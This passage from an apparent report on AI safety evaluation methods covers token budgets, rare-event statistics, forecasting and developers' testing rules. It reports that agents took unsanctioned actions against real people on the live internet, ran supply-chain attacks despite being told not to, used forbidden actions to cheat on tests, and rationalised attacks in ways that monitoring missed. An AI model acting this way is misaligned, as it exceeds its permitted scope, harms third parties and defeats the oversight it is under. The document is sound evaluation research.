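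There is much less evidence on propensity. None of these researchers tested whether harmful tendencies in a base model predict harmful tendencies after post-training. The nearest result comes from Qin and colleagues, who checked for cheating by searching 24,000 of the ASAP trials for attempts to use the internet. They found 17 in which the model seemed to be looking for the official solution, but did not repeat the check on the post-trained models. A low rate before post-training may offer little reassurance, because reinforcement learning rewards success and could teach a model to cheat.

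Other habits in the same trials carried over poorly from the base models to the post-trained ones. As base models, Qwen3.5-35B made valid edits more often than MiMo-V2.5 (70% of trials compared with 62%), tested its work more often (86% compared with 77%), and submitted empty solutions less often (23% compared with 35%). After post-training, MiMo-V2.5 was better on all three. The scaffolds used before and after post-training differed, so post-training may not explain the whole reversal. But if ordinary working habits can change this much, there is little reason to assume that harmful habits stay the same.

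ASAP's opening steps would also complicate a propensity test. A base model continues the log it receives, so it may behave carefully because the first three steps came from a careful agent. An evaluator would have to vary the opening steps to find out how much of the behaviour came from the model itself.

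## What small token budgets miss: the UK AI Security Institute's study

The simplest way to make a trial cheaper is to lower its token budget. Until recently, raising the budget rarely changed the results, because models soon lost track of a long task and wasted the extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than hacking tests usually allowed.

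*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models gain from larger token budgets on seven benchmarks. Its results are the best evidence so far of what evaluators miss when they give each trial a small token budget. All seven benchmarks test capability, and only the two on hacking concern a dangerous skill.

### Budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens

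The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests expert knowledge, and HealthBench tests answers to medical questions. Each trial had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.

The study also includes earlier AISI results from two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per trial. In these tasks, the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Five models had attempted The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per trial. This test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that ends with the theft of data from a protected database.

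A model can use millions of tokens only if the scaffold lets it keep going. In the main experiment, when the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold used context compaction, replacing the older parts of the conversation with a summary the model had written. The model could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit again, up to 999 times. A trial ended early if a judge model found that the last three or more submissions were equivalent.

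In the main experiment, each model had ten trials per task, for a total of nearly 24,000 trials. In five of the ten, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been saved. The hacking tests had five trials per task, all with feedback, which is realistic because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

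A long trial also shows what would have happened with a smaller budget. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens that trial i had used when it first succeeded. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the success rate at budget t is

S(t) = (number of trials with κᵢ ≤ t) / (number of all trials)

An evaluator who runs trials with 50 million tokens can therefore calculate the score at 1 million, or any other smaller budget, without rerunning anything. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied lower caps to finished security trials in the same way. It describes comparisons between budgets made this way as the most credible, because both scores come from the same trials. The method can't show what the score would be above the budget used in the original trials.

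### Large gains on some benchmarks and almost none on others

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their caps with scores at the budgets other evaluators typically use. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the comparisons cover very different ranges.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Cap in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
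|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that neither software benchmark has much left to gain beyond typical budgets. This is true of SWE-Bench Pro, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 gained little mainly because its budget rose by only 37%, and all six models' scores were still climbing at the cap. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest time limit on the public leaderboard, 3.3 hours, while the median task gets 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1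 to 10 million tokens.

HealthBench is the clearest case where a small budget is enough. All six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, probably because a model has no way to check its answer to a medical question, whereas it can test code or an exploit by running it.

Hacking showed the most consistent gains. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million, which would be about six tasks in a suite of 71. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Two of the five models tested on it had levelled off by 100 million, Sonnet 4.5 probably because it got stuck early on, and Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

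Larger budgets may help less with security work other than hacking. *Beyond Success Rate* found that agents' success on Cybench, another set of hacking tasks, also rose with spending. But on a test of investigating attacks, the agents that spent the most did not necessarily do best. They often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the important clue.

Part of the gain on the five main benchmarks came from letting models submit again. Between the first submission and the end of the trial, success rose by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (HLE). Feedback made the biggest difference on HLE, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. The scoring somewhat inflated these gains, because it counted a trial without feedback as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last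 submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

### Why a capped trial is not a failure

When a trial reaches its token cap, evaluators usually score it 0, the same as a wrong answer, even though they know only that the model did not succeed within that budget. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Medical studies have the same problem when they end while some patients are still alive, since the researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long.

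Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, give a simple example from mathematics. They asked a small model several times for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt gave the correct answer after 1,478 tokens, and another gave a wrong answer after 3,032. A third attempt reached the limit of 4,096 tokens while the model was still checking whether 43 was a factor. The correct answer is 97, so with more tokens the model might have found it or made a mistake on the way.

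Counting unfinished trials separately from failed ones shows how much a larger budget could change a score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 65.8% of the trials with feedback succeeded, 21.0% ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 13.2% ran out of tokens. With a larger budget, the score could therefore have been anywhere from 65.8% to 79.0%, depending on how many of the unfinished trials succeeded. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% ran out of tokens, so a larger budget alone could hardly have raised the score. A better scaffold might still raise it by helping the model try something new, since nearly all the failures there were cases of repetition.

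An evaluator has to run a capped trial for longer to find out which kind of failure it is. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) did this in a test where agents had to build a cheap tool to reproduce their own abilities. Of 60 trials, 21 had stopped at a cap of 5 million tokens. When the researchers repeated those 21 without a cap, some agents did much better, but most still fell short for other reasons. A capped trial is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can do the task.

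### Human working time and tokens

AISI found that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens. It looked at 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and recorded the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens = c × (human time)^k

where c is a constant and k is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and with 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many.

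AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. That is a rise of about 1,000-fold from a minute to an hour, whereas the formula, with an exponent of at most 1, gives a rise of no more than 60-fold. By the formula, if a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens, a 40-hour task takes between 13 and 40 million. The fitted exponent could be too low, though, because the data include only tasks that an agent solved within its budget, which would leave out the long tasks that need the most tokens.

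Human time is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on a single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' time estimates for 500 SWE-bench tasks with the tokens that agents used, and found a Kendall's τ of only 0.32. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. The relation is probably clearer in AISI's data because its tasks cover a much wider range of lengths, and because the minimum number of tokens a task needs varies less than the number used in an ordinary trial.

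The main consequence for a cheap test is that a low token cap cuts off long tasks, which are often the most dangerous, while leaving short ones untouched. Using a subset without the hardest tasks also saves money, but it loses many of the same long tasks.

### Why newer models gain more

A small token budget can make progress from one model to the next harder to see. Suppose an older model can solve 50 of 100 tasks, each within 2 million tokens. A newer model can solve the same 50 within that limit and another 30 within 50 million tokens, but only five of those 30 within 2 million. The score then rises from 50% to 55% with a cap of 2 million tokens, and from 50% to 80% with a cap of 50 million.

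The hacking results resemble this example. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two trials. The newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty within reach. The improvement was greatest on hard tasks. Newer models also succeeded more consistently on the tasks within their reach.

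The models also became more efficient. On the capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve, the newest model used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. As models improve, a small budget therefore becomes more adequate for old tasks, even though it misses successes on new ones.

Newer models gained more from larger token budgets on some benchmarks but not on others. The correlation (Kendall's τ) between a model's release date and its gain per tenfold increase in budget was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and FrontierMath, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

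The token budget changes estimates of how fast hacking ability is growing. AISI measures this ability by an 80% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if a model succeeds at it 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling time as 40–50 days, compared with 67–91 days at 2.5 million tokens. These figures depend on a curve fitted to a fairly small number of models and tasks, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

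McFadyen and colleagues tested hardly any unreleased models and no base models, but the same thing could happen within a training run. A small token budget may be enough for a weak early checkpoint that soon gets stuck. If later checkpoints learn to work productively for longer, a fixed budget would increasingly understate their ability, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped improving.

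### One long trial or ten short ones

An evaluator can also divide a fixed number of tokens among several independent trials and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. One long trial is called serial use of the budget, and several short ones are called parallel use. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single trial at the full cap with ten trials at a tenth of it:

| Benchmark | One long trial | Ten short trials | Total budget at which ten short trials become better |
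|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |

(For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counts as a success if it scores above the overall median.)

At the full token cap, ten short trials did better than one long trial on every benchmark. On the three benchmarks that require tools, though, one long trial was better until the budget neared the top of the range. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when it was split. Splitting also helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a hacker but harder for a patient seeking medical advice.

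In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain why short trials are a poor substitute for a long one. When a model can solve a task, the number of tokens it needs varies fairly little between trials. If a task usually takes about 10 million tokens, ten trials of 1 million will almost all fail. The success rate on a single task therefore rises steeply around a certain budget. That budget differs between tasks, so the average success rate over a whole benchmark rises smoothly.

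Long trials also have diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated the quality of their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. With ten times the budget, an evaluator could run ten independent attempts and keep the best, which would beat a single attempt with odds of 10 to 1, equivalent to a gain of 400 Elo points. At the largest budgets, every system gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase, averaged over all the benchmarks, so starting new attempts would eventually have been a better use of additional tokens than extending one.

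### Fewer tasks or smaller budgets

With a fixed total number of tokens, a larger budget per trial means fewer trials. One billion tokens are enough for 400 trials of 2.5 million tokens or 20 trials of 50 million, if every trial uses its full budget. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points with 400 trials and 11 with 20, even if each trial uses a different task.

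A larger sample at a small token budget gives a more precise estimate, but it may underestimate what a model can do. AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An estimate of this model's capability from the smaller budget would be 25 points too low, however many trials were run. An estimate from twenty trials at the larger budget would typically be off by about 10 points. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold should therefore accept fewer tasks in exchange for a larger budget. For ranking models of the same generation, more tasks at a small budget may well be better.

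McFadyen and colleagues faced the same choice and used no more than 100 tasks per benchmark, including only 100 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. This limits what their averages can show. Each of the 12 FrontierMath tasks is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points equals about 1.4 more tasks solved. The Last Ones is a single task on one simulated network, so its results may not apply to other networks.

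Large budgets are still affordable for testing finished models. At a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking trials cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, since many ended before the cap. Five trials on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. Running the same trials at 20 checkpoints would cost about $71,000.

To choose a cap, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, suggest calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all the trials divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and rises again at very large ones, where most of the extra tokens go to trials that won't succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for an attacker who wants to save money. But it is too low to show the most a model can do, because some rare successes may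 need a larger budget.

Continuing only some of the unfinished trials would use fewer tokens than raising the cap for all of them. Suppose that, of 100 trials capped at 2 million tokens, 20 succeed, 50 end in failure and 30 are unfinished. The evaluator continues ten of the 30, chosen at random, up to 50 million tokens, and four succeed. This suggests that about 12 of the 30 would have succeeded, which would bring the overall success rate to 32%. The estimate is rough, but it takes about a third as many extra tokens as continuing all 30. The software must be able to save the state of each trial, including the machines the agent was working on, and resume it later.

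Results at low budgets are also useful because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they show what people with few resources could do with a model, while results at high budgets show what a well-funded group could do. A skill that appears at 100,000 tokens is available to almost anyone. But even a 50-million-token trial costs only around $10, which an ordinary criminal could afford, and falling token prices would make larger budgets affordable for everyone.

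### Predicting the results of larger budgets

Evaluators could avoid much of this expense if they could predict the results of large-budget trials from small-budget ones. AISI lists this as an open question and is working on methods. An obvious approach is to extrapolate from success rates at smaller budgets. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so a model that scored 20% at 1 million tokens and 30% at 10 million should score about 37% at 50 million. The prediction would be too high on a benchmark where the model's success rate is about to level off.

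Trials with a very small token budget may also produce no successes to extrapolate from. In AISI's example of a model whose success rate goes from 5% to 30%, a straight line through the two points reaches zero at about 1 million tokens. An evaluator who capped the trials there would see no successes and couldn't distinguish this model from one that could never do the tasks.

Jorgensen and colleagues had some success with a more modest aim, telling successive generations of models apart. Their statistical model could do this using 20 trials capped at 1 million tokens each. The full evaluation has five trials on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per trial. If there were only 20 trials in total, they used at most 20 million tokens, compared with up to 27 billion for the full evaluation. But recognising that a model is better than its predecessor is easier than predicting its score.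 The researchers also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks matter most for safety.

Predictions from a single trial have done worse. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models and a conventional forecasting program could predict research agents' final scores from the first 5–20% of a trial's budget. None did better than assuming the score would stay the same, because agents often make no progress for long periods and then improve suddenly. Several trials of the same task were more informative together, giving a fair indication of which tasks had the most room for improvement. The ranking of tasks became more accurate as the number of trials per task rose from two to eight. An evaluator could use short trials this way to decide which tasks should get the large budgets.

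## Rare harmful actions and the number of trials needed to see them

With a larger token budget, evaluators can see what a model can do in a long trial. A propensity test also needs many trials, because a model may do something harmful only once in a hundred attempts. An evaluator who runs fewer trials to save money will probably miss this behavior.

### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose a model takes a certain harmful action in a share p of its trials. It avoids the action in any one trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another, the probability that it avoids the action in all n trials is

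(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model takes a harmful action in 1% of trials on average, a test of 20 trials will miss it 82% of the time, and a test of 100 trials will miss it 37% of the time.

The same formula shows what a clean result rules out. By the usual convention, a rate is still plausible if it would produce no events at least 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate therefore solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

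p ≈ 3/n

If 20 trials show no harmful actions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 15% (14% by the exact formula). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials with no harmful actions, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. AISI's hacking trials with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each, so running 300 or 3,000 of them would cost $3,000 or $30,000 for every model or checkpoint. Halving the number of trials doubles the rate that could go undetected. A stopping rule such as optstop's safeguard for low success rates can keep a test from ending too soon, but it can't reduce the number of trials needed.

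Detecting a change in a rate takes even more trials. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% between two checkpoints needs about 2,300 trials of each.

### Two results from 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 trials of seven models on a hacking challenge in July 2026. In 10 of them, the agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. At that average rate of 8.2%, a test of 20 trials would have missed the behaviour 18% of the time.

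The average hides large differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such an action in nine of its 43 trials (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (about 3%). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is very uncertain, because one event in 35 trials is compatible with any rate from below 0.1% to about 15%. The other five models took no such action in 44 trials between them, or about nine each. A rate as high as 28% is still plausible after nine trials with no events, so these results can't show that any of the five behaves better than Mythos 5.

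The second result comes from a simulation that AISI built after the incident. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave OpenAI models difficult hacking challenges and counted how often they attacked a software project unrelated to the challenge. Other language models simulated all the tools and the network, so the attacks could not harm anyone. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never completed one, but it attempted fewer of the scenarios.

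AISI has also measured how often models tried to cheat on its hacking tests, a milder misbehaviour in which they take an out-of-scope or forbidden action to complete the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the results. The table applies the formula to all these rates and adds two hypothetical ones.

| Behaviour | Rate | Chance that 20 trials miss it | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it |
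|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack, GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Live internet, Mythos 5 | 20.9% | 0.9% | 13 |
| Cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 7% | 23 |
| Live internet, all seven models | 8.2% | 18% | 36 |
| Cheating, Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 20% | 37 |
| Simulated attack, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 27% | 47 |
| Live internet, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 56% | 104 |
| Hypothetical | 1% | 82% | 299 |
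| Hypothetical | 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Twenty trials are plenty to see the harmful behaviour in GPT-6 Astra but too few to see it in its predecessor. Evaluators can't know in advance which kind of model they are testing, and a developer would want to notice the behaviour while it is still rare.

The simulated rates are also likely to be too low. Trials ended after 200 turns, when some models were still at an early stage of the attack, so Souly and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. Trials with a lower turn limit would have missed more of the attacks, just as they miss successes in a capability test.

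### Trials that share a cause

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but those in the July incident were not. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. In some trials, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. Ten harmful trials that share causes like these provide less information about the underlying rate than ten unconnected ones.

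Trials can also be correlated because they use the same scenario. Suppose half of all scenarios provoke the behaviour in 58.4% of trials and the other half never do, so that the average is 29.2%, the same as GPT-6 Astra's. Twenty trials in 20 different scenarios would miss the behaviour 0.1% of the time. Five trials in each of four scenarios would miss it 6.6% of the time, and 20 trials in one scenario would miss it half the time. As with ordinary agent tasks, adding scenarios is therefore better than repeating them. Souly and colleagues used 100 scenarios, with five trials in each.

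### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

A harmful action too rare to see in a test can still matter when a model has millions of users. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in the material it was reading. If each attack independently has a 0.21% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks will succeed.

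*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test. The method measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how likely the prompt is to produce the harmful output, even if it hasn't done so yet. Much of the risk in wide use comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method extrapolates from the highest ones in the test to the even higher ones that should turn up among many more prompts.

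Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −ln(−ln Q(n)) rises roughly in a straight line as ln n increases, so they fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger n. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻³ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻². The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 3 to 2, when n increases tenfold. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third. One prompt in 10,000 would then reach 10^(−1.33), or 4.6%, and one in 100,000 would reach 10^(−0.89), or 13%.

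The forecasts are rough but useful. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the results from all the prompts instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time. Two of the four models were base models, so the method doesn't require post-training, but none of the four was a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training.

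Jones and colleagues also forecast harmful choices, which are closer to what a propensity test measures. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On average, the forecast of the highest probability of a harmful answer was off by 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when no job description in the test had yet made the harmful answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most needed. Forecasts of how many job descriptions would make the harmful answer more likely were typically off by a factor of about 11.

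None of this involved agents working over many steps, and multiple-choice answers may be a poor substitute for actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated versions of the most serious case from the July incident. Six of them frequently went ahead with the attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. A forecast based on their answers would have been far too optimistic.

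The method is also expensive to apply to agents. Evaluators can read the probability of one fixed sentence from a model's output in a single pass. But an agent can do the same harm through many trajectories, so evaluators would have to estimate the elicitation probability by running each scenario many times. Running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each would cost $184,000 at the $1.84 per trial from Kapoor and Stroebl's leaderboard. Because the forecast uses only the ten highest values, Jones and colleagues suggest dropping prompts once they are clearly not among the highest. This could remove most of the cost, but they have not tried it.

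### Importance sampling

Importance sampling runs more trials in the situations where harm is most likely and then corrects for having done so. If a situation makes up a share u of ordinary use and a share t of the test, each harmful trial in that situation counts as u/t of a trial:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ hᵢ × uᵢ/tᵢ

Here hᵢ is 1 if trial i was harmful and 0 if it was not.

Suppose 1% of an agent's ordinary tasks are nearly impossible, and the agent does something harmful in 30% of those and never in the rest. The overall rate is 0.3%, so ordinary sampling would need about 1,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful action. Now suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials and uses nearly impossible tasks for half of them. About 15 trials are harmful. To correct for oversampling these tasks, the evaluator weights each harmful trial by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which gives an estimated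 rate of 15 × 0.02/100, or 0.3%. The standard error is about 0.07 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 5,900 trials for the same precision.

This large saving depends on knowing where the harm occurs. If the agent also misbehaves in 0.5% of its other tasks, the true overall rate is 0.8%. The 50 trials on those tasks would contain no harmful actions 78% of the time, so the estimate would usually stay near 0.3%. If one of those trials were harmful, it would count as nearly two trials and raise the estimate by about two percentage points. The evaluator also has to know how common each situation is in ordinary use, which perhaps only the developer can measure.

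Another version alters the model instead of the tasks. Evaluators nudge the model towards the harmful output and weight each result by how much less likely the unaltered model was to produce it. This is harder with agents because the corrections for each step multiply together. If the nudge makes each step of a 45-step trial 10% more likely, the whole trial becomes 73 times as likely, and a few trials with extreme weights can determine the estimate. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to make their own forecasts cheaper, but they report no results for it.

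A simpler method that already works with agents is to start a trial close to the point where the harmful action becomes possible. Souly and colleagues began most of their scenarios with a context-compaction summary describing failed attempts that never took place, and let the model continue from there. This saved the tokens the earlier steps would have used.

A rate measured this way applies only to trials that reach the starting point. If 5% of ordinary trials reach it and 60% of those end in an attack, the overall attack rate is 3%. The evaluator would need ordinary trials to estimate how often the starting point is reached, and Souly and colleagues did not try to estimate this.

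### Searching for scenarios that provoke the behaviour

Evaluators can also search for the situations most likely to provoke harm instead of sampling ordinary ones. For their simulation, Souly and colleagues had a language model write 100 scenarios, with guidance on what tends to provoke this kind of attack. A second model, the auditor, ran each scenario with an internal version of Petri, a tool for simulated tests of model behaviour. The auditor wrote the responses to the agent's commands and could return to an earlier point and try again, for example when the agent had noticed one of the auditor's mistakes. The researchers then studied more closely the ten scenarios that had provoked GPT-6 Astra most often in early testing. This work applied automated search to agents that work over many steps, though mostly starting from a summary instead of from the beginning.

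The main saving comes from reusing scenarios. Suppose two scenarios out of 100 provoke the harmful action in half of their trials and the others never do, for an average rate of 1%. Running every scenario three times would take 300 trials and have a 98% chance of finding at least one of the two. Five more trials of that scenario would then have a 97% chance of showing the action again. A developer could repeat those five trials at every later checkpoint for very little money. If the action did not appear, the developer would know only that this scenario no longer provokes it, and another scenario might.

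In the ten selected scenarios, GPT-6 Astra attacked in 26 of 50 trials. When the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. A test of 20 trials would almost certainly include at least one attack at the first rate, but would include none 18% of the time at the second. One line in the prompt could therefore change whether a short test detects any attacks.

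Forecasting can help evaluators decide how to search. Jones and colleagues considered an evaluator who can generate many attack prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a better one. Their forecasts picked the more productive option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice, and 79% when the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

A search can show that a behaviour exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. The 29.2% is GPT-6 Astra's rate in situations designed to provoke the behaviour, with a hard challenge, a record of failure, apparent internet access and the usual filters switched off. The simulation may also have affected the rate. The model often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the attacks.

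In a simulation based on more than 54,000 ordinary internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's scenarios, however, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks more than four times as often. Both results could be correct, since a model can behave better on most tasks and worse in a few extreme situations. AISI's scenarios are more useful for learning what could go wrong when an agent gets stuck on a hard task, while OpenAI's simulation gives a better estimate of how often users will meet a problem.

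Jones and colleagues add that a search may find examples too contrived to come up in practice, or may miss a real danger by looking in the wrong place. The second risk is considerable for AISI's method, since the researchers modelled their scenarios on past incidents. AISI says that finding new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question", as Help Net Security reports.

Developers can get cheaper evidence of how often harmful actions ordinarily occur by searching the records of trials they have already run. After its models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. But a review like this counts only the harm that the reviewer recognises. According to Järviniemi and colleagues,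 Anthropic's routine monitoring would probably not have flagged the behaviour in the company's own incident, because the model had wrongly explained it as acceptable in its reasoning.

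## Frequent light tests and occasional full ones in developers' and regulators' rules

Thorough tests cost too much to repeat at every checkpoint, because they need many trials to reveal a rare harmful action or many tokens to show what a model can do in a long attempt. Cheap tests can run often but miss more. Several sets of safety rules therefore combine the two by having developers run a light test frequently and follow an alarming result with a thorough one. Doctors do the same when they offer everyone a cheap screening test and send only some patients for a scan.

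### What the rules require

Most leading developers have published a policy on testing for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the tests typically take place during training and before and after deployment. The policies differ more in what prompts a test and how thorough it must be.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates light and full tests most clearly. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. OpenAI sets an indicator threshold for each test in advance, and a score above it suggests that the model may have reached the dangerous level. "Deep dives" then check whether the model has reached that level, for example through laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get harmful help from it. The framework ties this testing mainly to deployments,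 including internal use of agents much more capable than earlier ones, and sets no interval for testing within a training run.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

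Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "early warning evaluations". Each has an alert threshold set far enough below the dangerous level of capability that the model should not reach that level before the next test. The company says it may test more often or lower the threshold if progress speeds up.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of how far any training run has progressed. Each report goes well beyond test results to cover what the company's models can do, what could go wrong and how well its safeguards work. The first two reports are from February and August 2026.

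The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Developers who follow the code run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose. These can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model or which tools it can use. The light evaluations may be automated and don't have to meet the code's quality standards for full evaluations. Developers also complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

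Under the code, developers should also update their reports to regulators about every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment more loosely, as reassessing every six months whether a report needs updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if post-training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

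All these rules let developers decide how often to test during training. A developer could comply with most of them and still test a model very little until shortly before release.

### From multiples of compute to trigger points

The first policies were more specific and set intervals in multiples of effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

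| Developer | Earlier rule | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: test at every fourfold increase, and every three months | 2026: a Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | 2023: test at least at every doubling | 2025: test deployments that might reach a danger threshold |
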